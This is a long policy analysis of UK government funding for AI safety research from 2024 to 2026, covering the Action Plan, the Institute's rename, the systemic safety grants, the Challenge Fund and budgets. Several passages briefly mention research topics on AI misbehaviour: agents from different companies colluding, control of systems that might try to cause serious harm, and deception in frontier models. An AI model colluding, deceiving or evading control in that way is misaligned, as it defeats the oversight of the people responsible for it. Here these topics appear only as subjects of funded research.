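In recommendation 23 he asked the government to "continue to support and grow" the Institute, including its research on model testing, the foundations of safety and society's resilience to AI. He thought it needed continued investment to stay attractive to the best safety researchers. He also wanted ministers to clarify quickly how they would regulate frontier models, but made it a top priority that any new rules preserve the trust the Institute had built. Companies were giving it access to their models voluntarily, and a badly designed law might have put that at risk.

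Recommendation 29 was about assurance, meaning checks that an AI system works as its maker claims. Clifford proposed "investing significantly in the development of new assurance tools" to increase "trust and adoption". This would include expanding the Institute's "systemic AI safety fast grants programme", the £8.5m scheme it had launched in May 2024.

He wanted regulators to encourage safe innovation and to have more money for AI expertise, some of which he thought they needed urgently. He also asked them to report every year on how they had helped AI produce growth. If that failed to change their behaviour, he suggested considering a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license trials of AI products and override the relevant sector's regulator. He did not propose giving the Institute an equivalent power to stop a product.

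### The recommendations that could pay for academic safety work

The UK government said in its press release that it would take forward all 50 recommendations. In its formal reply, it agreed with 47, partially agreed with two (on a media data set and on immigration), and responded to the one on copyright by pointing to a consultation. Seven of the 47 could have brought money, people or computing time to university safety groups.

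| Recommendation | What the government agreed to do | Responsible body | Sum announced since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold | Start a new supercomputer and publish a computing strategy | DSIT | Up to £2bn for all public computing |
| 3. Appoint independent directors to allocate computing time | Publish plans for allocating it | DSIT | No separate sum |
| 18. Create a leading AI scholarship | Explore the right level of study and open a scheme by autumn 2026 | DSIT with UKRI | £17.2m |
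| 22. Fund 40 more Turing AI fellowships | Expand the fellowships by 2026/27 | DSIT with UKRI | £25.2m for Pioneer Fellowships |
| 23. Support and grow the Institute | Confirm its funding in Spending Reviews | DSIT | £240m |
| 29. Support AI assurance, including safety grants | Seek to prioritise more money for the grants | DSIT | £11m for an assurance fund |
| 30. Consider the full potential of the Alan Turing Institute | Work with it on advanced research | DSIT with UKRI and the Turing Institute | None given |

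The January 2025 response gave no sum for any of them. "Agree" also did not always mean that DSIT accepted everything Clifford had asked for. For example, he wanted 15 Pioneer Fellowships for specialists from other fields and 25 fellowships for AI researchers, but DSIT agreed to expand the programme without accepting either number.

Only recommendation 29 referred to an existing grant scheme for safety research outside government. An alignment group could benefit from more computing time or another PhD student, but it would have to compete for them with every other branch of AI. DSIT's promise on the grants was weak, because officials could "seek to prioritise additional funding" without receiving any from the Treasury.

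University leaders seem to have read the plan mainly as a computing policy. Tim Bradshaw, chief executive of the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, welcomed the new supercomputer and complained that the UK had lacked a clear AI strategy. He did not mention safety in his published comment.

### The document without the word "safety"

When the Institute changed its name in February 2025, Jennings-Trace wrote in TechRadar that the government's "Plan for Change", released in January, did not mention "harm", "safety" or "threat". The article, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, credited this observation to TechCrunch.

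Starmer called his government's whole programme the Plan for Change, and AI was supposed to help deliver it. Three documents about AI came out with the January announcement, and the claim applies to only one of them.

| Document | "Safety" | "Harm" | "Threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, including Kyle's foreword | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Government response | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Press release, leaving out comments from outside organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

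The counts include only whole words, so they leave out "safe" and "safely", as well as "threatens", which Kyle used once about jobs. Five of the response's eight uses of "safety" are in headings or recommendations copied from Clifford.

The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), also contains the phrase TechRadar quoted about putting AI "into the veins" of the country. Neither of the other documents contains the phrase. The word "safety" appears only once in the release, in a supportive comment from the software company Salesforce.

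Journalists also had the release before the full plan. Fortune (2025) reported from it before Starmer's speech on Monday 13 January, and the BBC reported that day that the government had not yet published its plans in full. TechCrunch's claim was therefore probably right about the announcement, but it is wrong about the Action Plan. An academic who believed it would have had no reason to look for the plan's recommendations on the Institute and its grants.

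### Compared with the language of Bletchley

Only a comparison with a text from 2023 can show whether the missing words reflect a change in ministers' language since the Bletchley summit. The table compares two passages on similar subjects. The first is 135 words from DSIT's founding paper for the Institute, explaining why the government needed it. The second is the 171-word opening of Clifford's section on regulation, safety and assurance. The counts in the table include plurals and compounds such as "pro-innovation".

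| Term | Founding paper, November 2023 | Action Plan, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 1 | 1 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation | 0 | 3 |
| Growth | 0 | 2 |

Clifford referred to risk and safety almost as often as DSIT had, but he added references to innovation and growth. He also gave a different reason for caring about safety, arguing that it could, like regulation and assurance, "drive innovation and economic growth too". In 2023 DSIT had argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests involving national security secrets.

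Both passages are so short that one more sentence in either could change the result. DSIT was describing a safety organisation, whereas Clifford was writing about the whole economy. Growth was also a familiar theme by then, since Sunak's ministers had made promises about public services and adoption when they launched the Taskforce in April 2023.

Counting words also misses what they mean. The single "threat" in the Action Plan refers to software that police forces use. Three of its 14 uses of "safety" are in the Institute's name, which dropped the word a month later. Six of its nine uses of "risk" or "risks" refer to the danger of falling behind or of investing too little or too much, or to a willingness to gamble. None of these counts can show how much a government will spend on safety research.

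### The position a year later

On 29 January 2026 the government published a progress report and an online dashboard with the status of each recommendation. Number 10's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* By its own count, the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations.

That figure is hard to interpret because the recommendations range from appointing officials to transforming public services. The technology trade body techUK welcomed the progress in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), but argued that success would depend more on the use of AI across the country than on the number of actions marked as complete.

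The next table follows the commitments closest to safety, using the UK government's progress report except for the entry on copyright.

| Commitment or recommendation, January 2025 | Position, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confirm the Institute's funding | £240m in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Consult on a law for the most powerful models | Not mentioned |
| Make the Institute a statutory body | Not mentioned |
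| Seek more money for the systemic safety grants | Not mentioned |
| Support the development of AI assurance | A roadmap, an £11m fund and a new measurement centre |
| Help regulators build AI expertise | £3.6m AI Capability Fund and £8.9m Regulators' Pioneer Fund |
| Set up regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials of new products | Some running; consultation on a larger one, the AI Growth Lab |
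| Have regulators report yearly on innovation | Reporting yet to begin |
| Reform copyright rules on text and data mining | Not begun |

The Institute had grown to over 100 researchers, from just over 30 in May 2024, helped by a new headhunting team with recruiters from companies including X and Google DeepMind. Ministers named only companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as the recruits' former employers, so the report doesn't show how many came from universities. The Institute had tested 30 frontier models, and its staff had 10 peer-reviewed papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for machine learning research.

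The promises that would have given the Institute legal authority were not mentioned. Parliament creates a statutory body by law, usually with defined duties, so it is harder for ministers to close the body or change its purpose. DSIT had put a date of spring 2025 on its response to recommendation 23, which covered the Institute's funding, its legal status and the consultation on a law. But Clifford's recommendation was only to support and grow the Institute, so the government could count it as met once the funding was settled.

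Other regulatory work was also only partly complete after the first year, according to MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026). Work on the copyright reform had yet to begin, according to *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a summary of the dashboard by the law firm CMS. The reform was meant to make it easier for companies to train models on published material, while giving rights holders some control. Its delay therefore set back AI developers more than safety, and it shows that ministers did not always put growth measures first.

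### What became of the assurance money

The £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund was the main new funding to follow from recommendation 29, and its first round was due to open in spring 2026. Ministers wanted to create a domestic market in which companies could buy trusted checks on their AI systems, and were considering using the fund to test such checks alongside new AI products in the UK's AI Adoption Hubs. The new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, was to help set standards for testing.

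A university group might receive some of this money to develop a better test, especially if it partners with a company that could sell it. The work would probably suit the academics on Responsible AI UK's auditing project better than an alignment group. A hospital buying software to read X-rays, for example, wants to know that it works as claimed, while a researcher studying deception in frontier models may need years to produce anything that could be sold.

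Clifford had asked for new assurance tools and an expanded grants programme, which he treated as one way to fund the tools. The government set up an assurance fund, and its progress report did not mention the grants. Both the fund and the grants reasonably count as support for AI safety, but university researchers could use the grants to study research questions that had no customer.

DSIT, the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had also begun a research programme on secure computing systems for AI. The programme is AI security research because it aims to protect data and machines. Ministers did not state a budget for it in the progress report.

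### Why Sovereign AI is not a grant route

The largest sum linked to the plan's third part is up to £500m for the Sovereign AI Unit. Clifford proposed the unit in recommendation 50, with a mandate to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". He wanted the state to pick promising companies and help them become "national champions", as Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board did in the 1960s.

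The Sovereign AI Unit mainly invests in companies, which gives the state a share in their success, whereas research councils do not expect to profit from their grants. Clifford expected the UK to gain "economic upside" and influence over how companies govern frontier AI in return for giving them money, computing time, data and help with recruitment. A university safety group has no shares to sell, and if its members founded a company to sell testing software, investors would have a say in the company's priorities.

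The UK government described the £500m as money to "invest in and support UK AI companies", and chose the venture capitalist James Wise to chair the unit. Universities can still benefit from the unit, whose early support included computing time for MACE, a Cambridge project that models how materials behave, and £8m for OpenBind, a consortium building a data set for drug discovery. The unit also expanded a fellowship run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC. However, neither MACE nor OpenBind is about AI safety, and the progress report includes no open competition for academics.

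Clifford made a safety argument for the unit. He expected the countries that decide how AI systems operate, "including their approach to safety", to have enormous influence, and thought the UK could be one of those countries only if it had its own frontier companies. His argument is plausible if one of those companies becomes a leading developer, but until then a stake in a British start-up gives the government no say over the American models that the Institute tests.

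### A condition of growth, or second to it

Ministers presented safety as a condition of AI's economic benefits. In a written statement in February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle described the prosperity he expected from the plan and added, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents." In the progress report a year later, ministers called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth". Adam Leon Smith, a Fellow of BCS, the professional body for computing, welcomed Clifford's recognition of AI safety.

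*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), by another law firm, Taylor Wessing, made a similar point and attributed it to the government. Starmer's press release had presented the plan as "a marked move from the previous government's approach". Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits the UK with inventing the state-backed AI safety institute, a model that seven others have since followed, but the article's full title adds that UK policy then "took a sharp turn".

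None of the 50 recommendations requires an AI system to pass a safety test before it is adopted. Hospitals, councils and companies could adopt AI before the Institute had finished its research. The promised law for the most powerful models might have created such a requirement, but it is missing from the progress report.

The funding gives more support to the ministers' account. Starmer's government kept the Institute it had inherited from Sunak and gave it £240m, or 12 per cent of the £2bn that the 2025 Spending Review assigned to the Action Plan. That is a lot for an organisation of its size, and hard to explain if ministers saw safety as only for show. The Sovereign AI Unit could receive up to twice that amount for companies.

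On balance, the commitments fit the lawyers' description better, although the Institute is a large exception. Safety was the main subject of two of the 50 recommendations, and even there Clifford justified it partly by the influence, trust and adoption it would bring. Ministers protected the government's own safety research but created no new safety fund for academics in January 2025, so the amount universities received would depend on how much of its budget the Institute passed on.

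### Funding record

- Announced: up to £523.5m, made up of up to £500m for Sovereign AI, £11m for assurance and £12.5m for regulators. This leaves out the Institute's £240m and the sums for computing, scholarships and fellowships.
- Traceable to universities: unknown; the one university project named in the progress report received computing time.
- Narrow AI safety: unknown for the assurance fund; none of the Sovereign AI research projects named by January 2026.

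## How the change from "Safety" to "Security" altered what could be funded

Kyle announced the Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a month after the government published the Action Plan, and promised that the Institute's work "won't change". The Institute had opened one grant scheme four months before the speech and opened another 19 days after it, so academics could check his promise by comparing the terms of the two schemes. The second scheme was better than the first for alignment researchers and worse for researchers on bias.

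### What Kyle announced

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would study such crimes with the Home Office. The Institute would also assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

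Kyle gave more detail on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. In the letter, Kyle (2025) said his department was already dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme for reducing discrimination by AI systems. He gave no budget for either, so academics working on bias could not tell from the letter whether any money was left to apply for.

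The letter also covered a danger missing from the list in the Munich press release, which included weapons, hacking and fraud. Citing the international report led by Bengio, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Alignment researchers work on the risks from the models themselves, and anyone who had read only the press release might have assumed that the Institute had dropped that problem.

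In his written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Hogarth, still the chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. His own record gives this some support, since he put national security risks first when he ran the Taskforce in 2023. But the Institute started with a wider remit. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, recalled that its stated goal in November 2023 was to explore all the risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". Kyle's claim therefore described the Institute's main testing work more fairly than its full original remit.

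No law defined the remit, so he could narrow it in a speech. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, counts two shifts in the Institute's mandate within 15 months and notes that the Institute was created by ministerial decision rather than legislation. A university group deciding whether to build its research around the Institute's grants had to consider that the mandate might change again.

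### The grants announced in Seoul

Donelan announced the Institute's first grant programme on 22 May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. The programme offered up to £8.5m for research on how society could adapt to AI (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). In guidance published the same day, the Institute invited researchers "in any field" and promised about 20 small grants, followed by a chance to bid for larger ones (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). Shahar Avin, on secondment from Cambridge, led the programme.

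The term "systemic" safety was new to many of the people the AI Safety Institute hoped would apply for its grants. The Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, defines it as safeguarding societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of using AI. It contrasts this with model safety, which means testing models for harmful capabilities and finding technical ways to reduce the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, written before the rename, illustrates the difference with cyber-attacks. A model safety researcher tests whether a model can help an attacker, while a systemic safety researcher studies how easily the attack would bring down a power grid or a hospital, and how to protect them.

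This distinction decided who could get money. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* used misinformation as an example. Retraining a model to give more accurate answers was "out of scope for this call", but a project to help people trust genuine digital content, even when AI output was unreliable, was in scope. The Institute was also less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer than five years to develop.

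Much of the work that counts as narrow AI safety therefore fell outside the AI Safety Institute's first grant programme. An alignment group that wanted to train a model not to deceive its users could not get a grant for that project, however good it was. The Institute's own staff were already working on models, so it wanted outside researchers to cover what its staff did not. But university groups without access to the Institute's staff or unreleased models gained nothing from this division of labour.

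The list of suggested subjects was otherwise broad, covering ten sectors, from education and the law to farming and the emergency services, and general problems such as how insurers should price the risk of a rare catastrophe. Several suggestions concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One was to give agents identifiers so that people could trace their actions, and another was to test whether agents from different companies might collude. The Institute also asked whether AI in transport had "systemic biases" that affected people's access to services, and warned that AI in emergency response might reinforce existing biases.

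Labour had taken office by the time the programme opened. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (15 October 2024) offered £4m in the first phase. Kyle introduced it by saying that he was focused on "speeding up the adoption of AI" and that adoption depended on public trust. He was already defending safety grants as a route to growth four months before he changed the Institute's name.

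### Who won

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024) gave applicants six weeks to apply for up to £200,000 each for 12-month projects. It told them to expect a final decision by mid-January 2025 and to be ready to start on 5 February. That timetable suited groups that already employed someone who could do the work.

The programme received more than 300 applications. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the number to 82. An expert panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then judged the shortlist. The Institute made the final selection itself, considering the programme's aims as well as the panel's advice, whereas EPSRC normally follows the panel's ranking.

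The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* names the 20 winners, a success rate of less than 7 per cent. Universities lead 17 of the projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and Newton's Tree, a company whose project is about the use of language models in clinics. The subjects include:

- AI risk training for trade union members
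- the use of AI agents in judges' decisions
- cameras and microphones in wearable devices that record bystanders
- disinformation that could cause public disorder after a terrorist attack or similar emergency
- synthetic data in the development of driverless cars.

A few of the winners study how AI systems behave, despite the emphasis on society. Adel Bibi's team at Oxford evaluates the safety of agents that operate a computer. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, study how an AI system should decide when neither of two options is clearly better. The Institute hopes their work will lead to "more aligned choices". A team at Edinburgh studies agents in competitive and cooperative games, and Yali Du at King's College London evaluates whether groups of agents cooperate. Du's project is probably the one that Richard Willis, from the King's and Imperial doctoral centre, was due to join.

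Judging by their titles and the Institute's summary, these four come closest to narrow AI safety. At the maximum grant, they would total £800,000. They also show that the line between a model and the system around it was less firm in practice than in the guidance. Research on how several agents affected each other could qualify more easily than research on why a single agent misbehaved.

### The Challenge Fund

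The second scheme opened on 5 March 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5m for work on areas critical to national security, and said that it would increase public confidence, adoption and growth. At £50,000 to £200,000 each, the money would fund 25 to 100 projects.

The new name influenced the choice of research subjects less than the press release suggested. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three are squarely within AI safety in the narrow sense. Safeguards are protections that stop people from misusing a model. Control means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* describes alignment much as researchers did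 before the rename.

Hogarth also used the old vocabulary, calling alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in "technical AI safety". The minister for AI, Feryal Clark, wanted systems "with safety baked in from the start". An alignment researcher who had found nothing to apply for in October could now apply under a heading that named their field.

The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) set out less convenient terms. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, then a full proposal, which a member of the Institute's staff, called a research sponsor, helped them improve. Each stage could take 12 weeks to decide. The Institute would pay at the end of the project, once it had approved a final report, although it might agree to some earlier payments. Until then, a university would have had to cover the researcher's salary, which a small charity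 might not have been able to do.

Applicants objected. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reported over a hundred applications and changed the terms. Successful applicants would now get monthly payments in arrears. The Institute's *Grants* page also shortened the wait to between two and four weeks for a first decision and four weeks for a final one. At the same time, the Institute revised its list of priority areas to fit its own research agenda more closely.

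Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts, records that the fund closed on 1 August. The Institute does not appear to have published a list of winners, although it did for the systemic grants, so nobody outside the Institute can say how much of the £5m it awarded or whether a UK university received any of it.

### The two sets of rules

| | Systemic safety grants, October 2024 | Challenge Fund, March 2025 |
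|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | Universities, companies, charities and public bodies, with a lead based in the UK; up to 30 per cent of a grant could go abroad | Universities, research bodies and non-profits in the UK or abroad |
| Priority topics | Risks to society and infrastructure from frontier AI over two to five years | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience |
| Required benefits | "innovative, relevant, feasible, and actionable" work, with results made public and any software released on an open-source licence | "clear pathways to impact", and research that would not happen without the grant |
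| Exclusions | Work on making the models themselves safer | Companies; by June 2025, work outside the Institute's remit |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |

Universities could apply to both schemes. For the systemic grants, they competed with British companies, which could also lead projects. The Challenge Fund excluded companies but let universities in other countries apply directly. This may have made it harder for a British alignment group to win funding, since several of the best-known groups in the field are American. It also means that the fund's £5m cannot all count as money for UK universities.

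### Three proposals under both schemes

Three invented proposals, each from a British university group, show what the change meant in practice.

| Proposal | Systemic safety grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring tools | Eligible if it studied the labour market, but not if it repaired the model | Very unlikely |
| Deepfakes in elections | Eligible | Probably eligible |
| Safeguards against misuse | Not eligible if the safeguard was part of the model | Eligible, as a named priority |

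Suppose the first group wants to know whether language models that screen job applications reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. In October 2024 it could not have asked for money to retrain the model, for the same reason that the Institute ruled out retraining a model to be more accurate. It could have studied the effect on the labour market instead. If most large employers buy the same screening tool, an applicant who scores poorly on it may be rejected everywhere, a problem that no single employer would notice. The Institute had asked for work on excessive reliance on AI and described its scope as "deliberately broad", naming the economy among the areas it covered. The group would still have needed to show that frontier AI was involved, which would have ruled out studying an older program that sorts CVs by keyword.

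Five months later, the same group could still have submitted an expression of interest. The Challenge Fund did not explicitly exclude bias research, and it welcomed "other innovative and impactful topics" beyond its priorities. But Kyle had told Parliament that the Institute's work didn't centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and by June the Institute was asking for research that "aligns with AISI's remit". An official reading both statements would have had little choice but to reject the proposal. By then, the group would have done better to apply to one of UKRI's responsible AI programmes, if one had a competition open.

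The second group wants to digitally sign genuine campaign videos and test whether this makes voters harder to fool with forged ones. This was close to an ideal systemic project. Ministers had named deepfakes in the first line of their announcement, democracy and the media were among the ten sectors, and the Institute had listed building "user trust in legitimate digital content" as an example of work it would fund.

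The proposal would also have had a reasonable chance under the Challenge Fund, as work on societal resilience. Kyle had spoken in Munich of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", which fairly describes someone forging a candidate's speech. But he had also said the Institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Proving that a video is genuine does not require anyone to judge political opinions, but the group would have been wise to leave out any study of which misleading posts a social media company should remove, because that would require such judgments.

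The third group, by contrast, benefits from the change. It wants to train a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, then hire people to try to get round the refusals. This is model safety, which the Institute had defined as including "technical mitigations that minimise risk" and had excluded from the systemic programme. To apply in October, the group would have had to move the safeguard outside the model, for instance by building a tool to help companies that make DNA to order spot dangerous requests, one of the Institute's own examples. From March it could submit the original idea under the first of the four priorities. It would mainly have had to explain why the research "would not otherwise occur", given that AI companies already pay for work on their own safeguards.

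### How much of this was the rename

The change of name explains the result for bias better than it explains the other two results. Ministers had announced that bias was not the Institute's focus, and the later wording about its remit put that into practice. Without the rename, a group studying hiring tools could have pointed to the November 2023 goal and argued that it covered their subject.

It is harder to attribute the funding for safeguards and alignment to the rename. The Institute's staff had worked on both since 2023, and the 19 days after the rename were a short time to design a fund, agree its budget and write the application forms. Officials had probably planned most of it beforehand. They may simply have moved on to research on models after funding a round on society. That summer the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a larger fund for alignment alone, so the March priorities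 were not left over from an abandoned policy.

Kyle's assurance was therefore roughly right for narrow AI safety, which became easier to fund after he gave it, but misleading for academics who had taken the Institute's original goal literally. They lost a possible source of grants, though perhaps one that had never funded much of their work. None of the 20 systemic projects has "bias" in its title, and the Institute had invited those applications before anyone outside government knew that the name would change.

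### The remaining £4.5 million

The first phase of the systemic grants accounts for £4m of the £8.5m that Donelan announced. In October 2024 ministers promised that the rest would become available "as further phases are launched". The Institute told applicants that one of the main ways it would judge the first phase was by whether it identified promising subjects for larger grants in the second. Clifford then recommended expanding the programme, and the government agreed to look for more money.

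There is no official sign that the second phase took place. By June 2025 the Institute's grants page listed the systemic programme as closed and did not mention another round. In August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund to try the Alignment Project instead. This was useful advice for researchers who studied AI agents, but much less useful for those who had proposed research on AI in schools. The government's progress report of January 2026 did not mention the grants.

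Werner (2024), in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research*, claims otherwise. He added an update in September 2025 saying that DSIT had confirmed a second phase of £4m to £4.5m that July. The article is on the website of BABL AI, which sells AI audits, and its account of the first phase does not match the Institute's list of winners. Werner describes projects on deepfakes in elections, and others led jointly with researchers in the United States, but no title on the list refers to elections and the only overseas partners are in Canada and Australia. His claim about the second phase therefore needs better evidence.

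The remaining £4.5m probably never reached researchers as systemic safety grants. The Challenge Fund was worth nearly the same amount and opened just as the second phase might have been taking shape, so DSIT may have moved the money there. If so, ministers announced much of the same sum twice, and the two schemes together were worth about £9m rather than £13.5m. DSIT has not said that it moved the money, and an underspend or a later cut would explain the gap equally well.

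### Security research outside the Institute

Ministers had started to fund AI security research elsewhere before Kyle went to Munich. Pat McFadden, then the Cabinet Office minister responsible for national security, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.22m of initial funding. It brings together government bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre with partners that include Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute. It mainly studies attacks on AI systems and hostile states' use of AI. In February 2025, Kyle named it as one of the organisations the renamed Institute would work with.

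For universities, LASR is more like a partnership than a grant competition. Academics at the member institutions can benefit from it, but groups elsewhere have no obvious way to join. Some of the research overlaps with narrow AI safety, because a method for stopping an attacker from tampering with a model may also help stop the model from misbehaving. But a group that wanted to study deception in a model nobody had attacked would have had to find funding elsewhere.

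Kyle put more direct pressure on the Alan Turing Institute. In July 2025 he wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, saying that defence and national security should be at the centre of its work and that its five-year, £100m government grant might be reviewed. The Turing is a charity with its own trustees, so he could not rename it or rewrite its aims himself, but it depended heavily on public money. It promised to do more on defence, national security and the UK's own technological capabilities, while keeping its research on health and the environment. In September its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she was stepping down.

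The Turing had supported systemic safety research, and the Institute had named it as a partner in the programme in May 2024. In Carter's *UK putting £8.5m into research that helps protect society from AI risks*, Helen Margetts, a political scientist at the Turing, called funding AI safety "vital" for protecting people from misuse while making the most of AI's benefits. The Turing's own winning project, on disinformation during security incidents, fits ministers' later priorities well. Academics who worked with the Turing on fairness or public services had more reason to worry, since both it and the Institute had now been told to concentrate on security.

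### AI Now's objection

Some critics objected to the Institute's new partners rather than to the subjects it had dropped. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American organisation that studies the social effects of AI, focused on the agreement with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She argued that the armed forces could make the country less safe by adopting frontier models, because the models have security flaws of their own and an adversary might extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the Institute would investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to such systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

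The government does not seem to have answered her directly. The closest it came was a statement ten days later, in which Kyle defended working with AI companies because it allowed the government to run "scientifically informed tests" of new capabilities, and promised to examine models from every country. Neither point answers her objection, because the Institute still depended on the companies' goodwill for access and so had a reason to avoid offending them. On the day of the rename, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests, on using AI in public services.

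Her argument is a good reason to fund universities, whose researchers can examine open-weight models without asking a company's permission. The Challenge Fund went some way towards this by excluding companies. But it did not make the researchers independent of the Institute, whose staff helped shape their proposals and expected regular progress meetings. A group that thought the Institute's own tests were too weak could apply for money to show it, but it would have been applying to the Institute itself.

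Academics who applied for the grants appear to have said little publicly about the name change. The complaints the Institute acknowledged were about slow decisions, unclear rules on costs and late payment. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* presented Bibi's and Hawes's work as part of an effort to make AI "more resilient, transparent and trustworthy", which would have suited the Institute under either name. Applicants had reason to be tactful, since the same officials would judge their next proposals. Many may also have cared less about the name than about whether their university would be paid before the project ended.

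### Funding record

- Announced: £13.5m, made up of £8.5m for systemic safety grants and £5m for the Challenge Fund. This leaves out the Laboratory for AI Security Research.
- Traceable to universities: unknown; universities lead 17 of the 20 systemic projects, worth at most £3.4m together.
- Narrow AI safety: at most about £0.8m of the systemic grants; unknown for the Challenge Fund.

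## The Institute's budget in the 2025 Spending Review and the 2026 Budget

The Institute funds its grants from its own budget, which ministers have set twice since it changed its name. Reeves gave it £240m in June 2025, and Healey added £120m in October 2026. Neither said how much of the money was for universities.

### From £66m to £60m a year

In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published the Institute's budget by year. The Institute had £66m for 2025/26 and would then receive the £240m as £60m in each of the four years to March 2030. Mint later mentioned the £240m alongside an annual budget of about £66m, but the £66m was for 2025/26, the year before the £240m began.

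The Institute's budget fell by 9 per cent in April 2026, from £66m to £60m, before Healey's increase. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, a fixed £60m will buy in 2029/30 what about £55m bought in 2025/26, a real cut of 16 per cent from the £66m.

In January 2026 the UK government said the £240m would "expand work on frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience", but DSIT had earlier described the money's purpose, in a footnote to its budget table, as "planned activity to maintain current operations". The yearly figures are more consistent with maintaining operations than expanding them. The settlement therefore gave academics little reason to expect the Institute to fund more outside research.

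The Institute's £240m runs to 2030 because it is in the research budget, and the Treasury treats research and development as capital. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and capital budgets until March 2030.

DSIT made these plans nine months before Burnham abolished it. The Institute has moved to the Cabinet Office, which is also setting up an "AI Taskforce", a strategy team for the prime minister that is unrelated to the 2023 Taskforce. Hogarth, who still chairs the Institute, warned in Raconteur that random reorganisations make civil servants leave. Replacing them would be expensive for the Institute because it competes with AI companies for staff.

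### How long the £120m has to last

The extra £120m first appeared in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period it would cover, but said in the same release that £23m for a new AI Economics Institute would last three years.

The yearly budget depends heavily on the missing dates. The table compares the existing £60m a year plus the £120m with the Taskforce's original £100m, which would be worth £110m now, assuming prices have risen by about a tenth since 2023.

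| If the £120m covers | Extra per year | Institute's total per year | Compared with £110m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120m | £180m | 64% more |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60m | £120m | 9% more |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m | 9% less |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m | 18% less |

The funding most likely covers three years. That would match the period of the AI Economics Institute's funding and end when the Institute's existing budget does. A four-year period would include 2026/27, which was already more than half over when Healey gave his speech. If the funding covers three years, the Institute will have £100m a year, 50% more than in 2025/26.

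A second uncertainty in the comparison with the Taskforce is that ministers gave no end date for its £100m of start-up money either. If that money had to last for the two financial years to March 2025, it was worth about £55m a year in today's prices. In that case, the Institute already had slightly more per year than the Taskforce did, even before the Budget, and could soon have almost twice as much.

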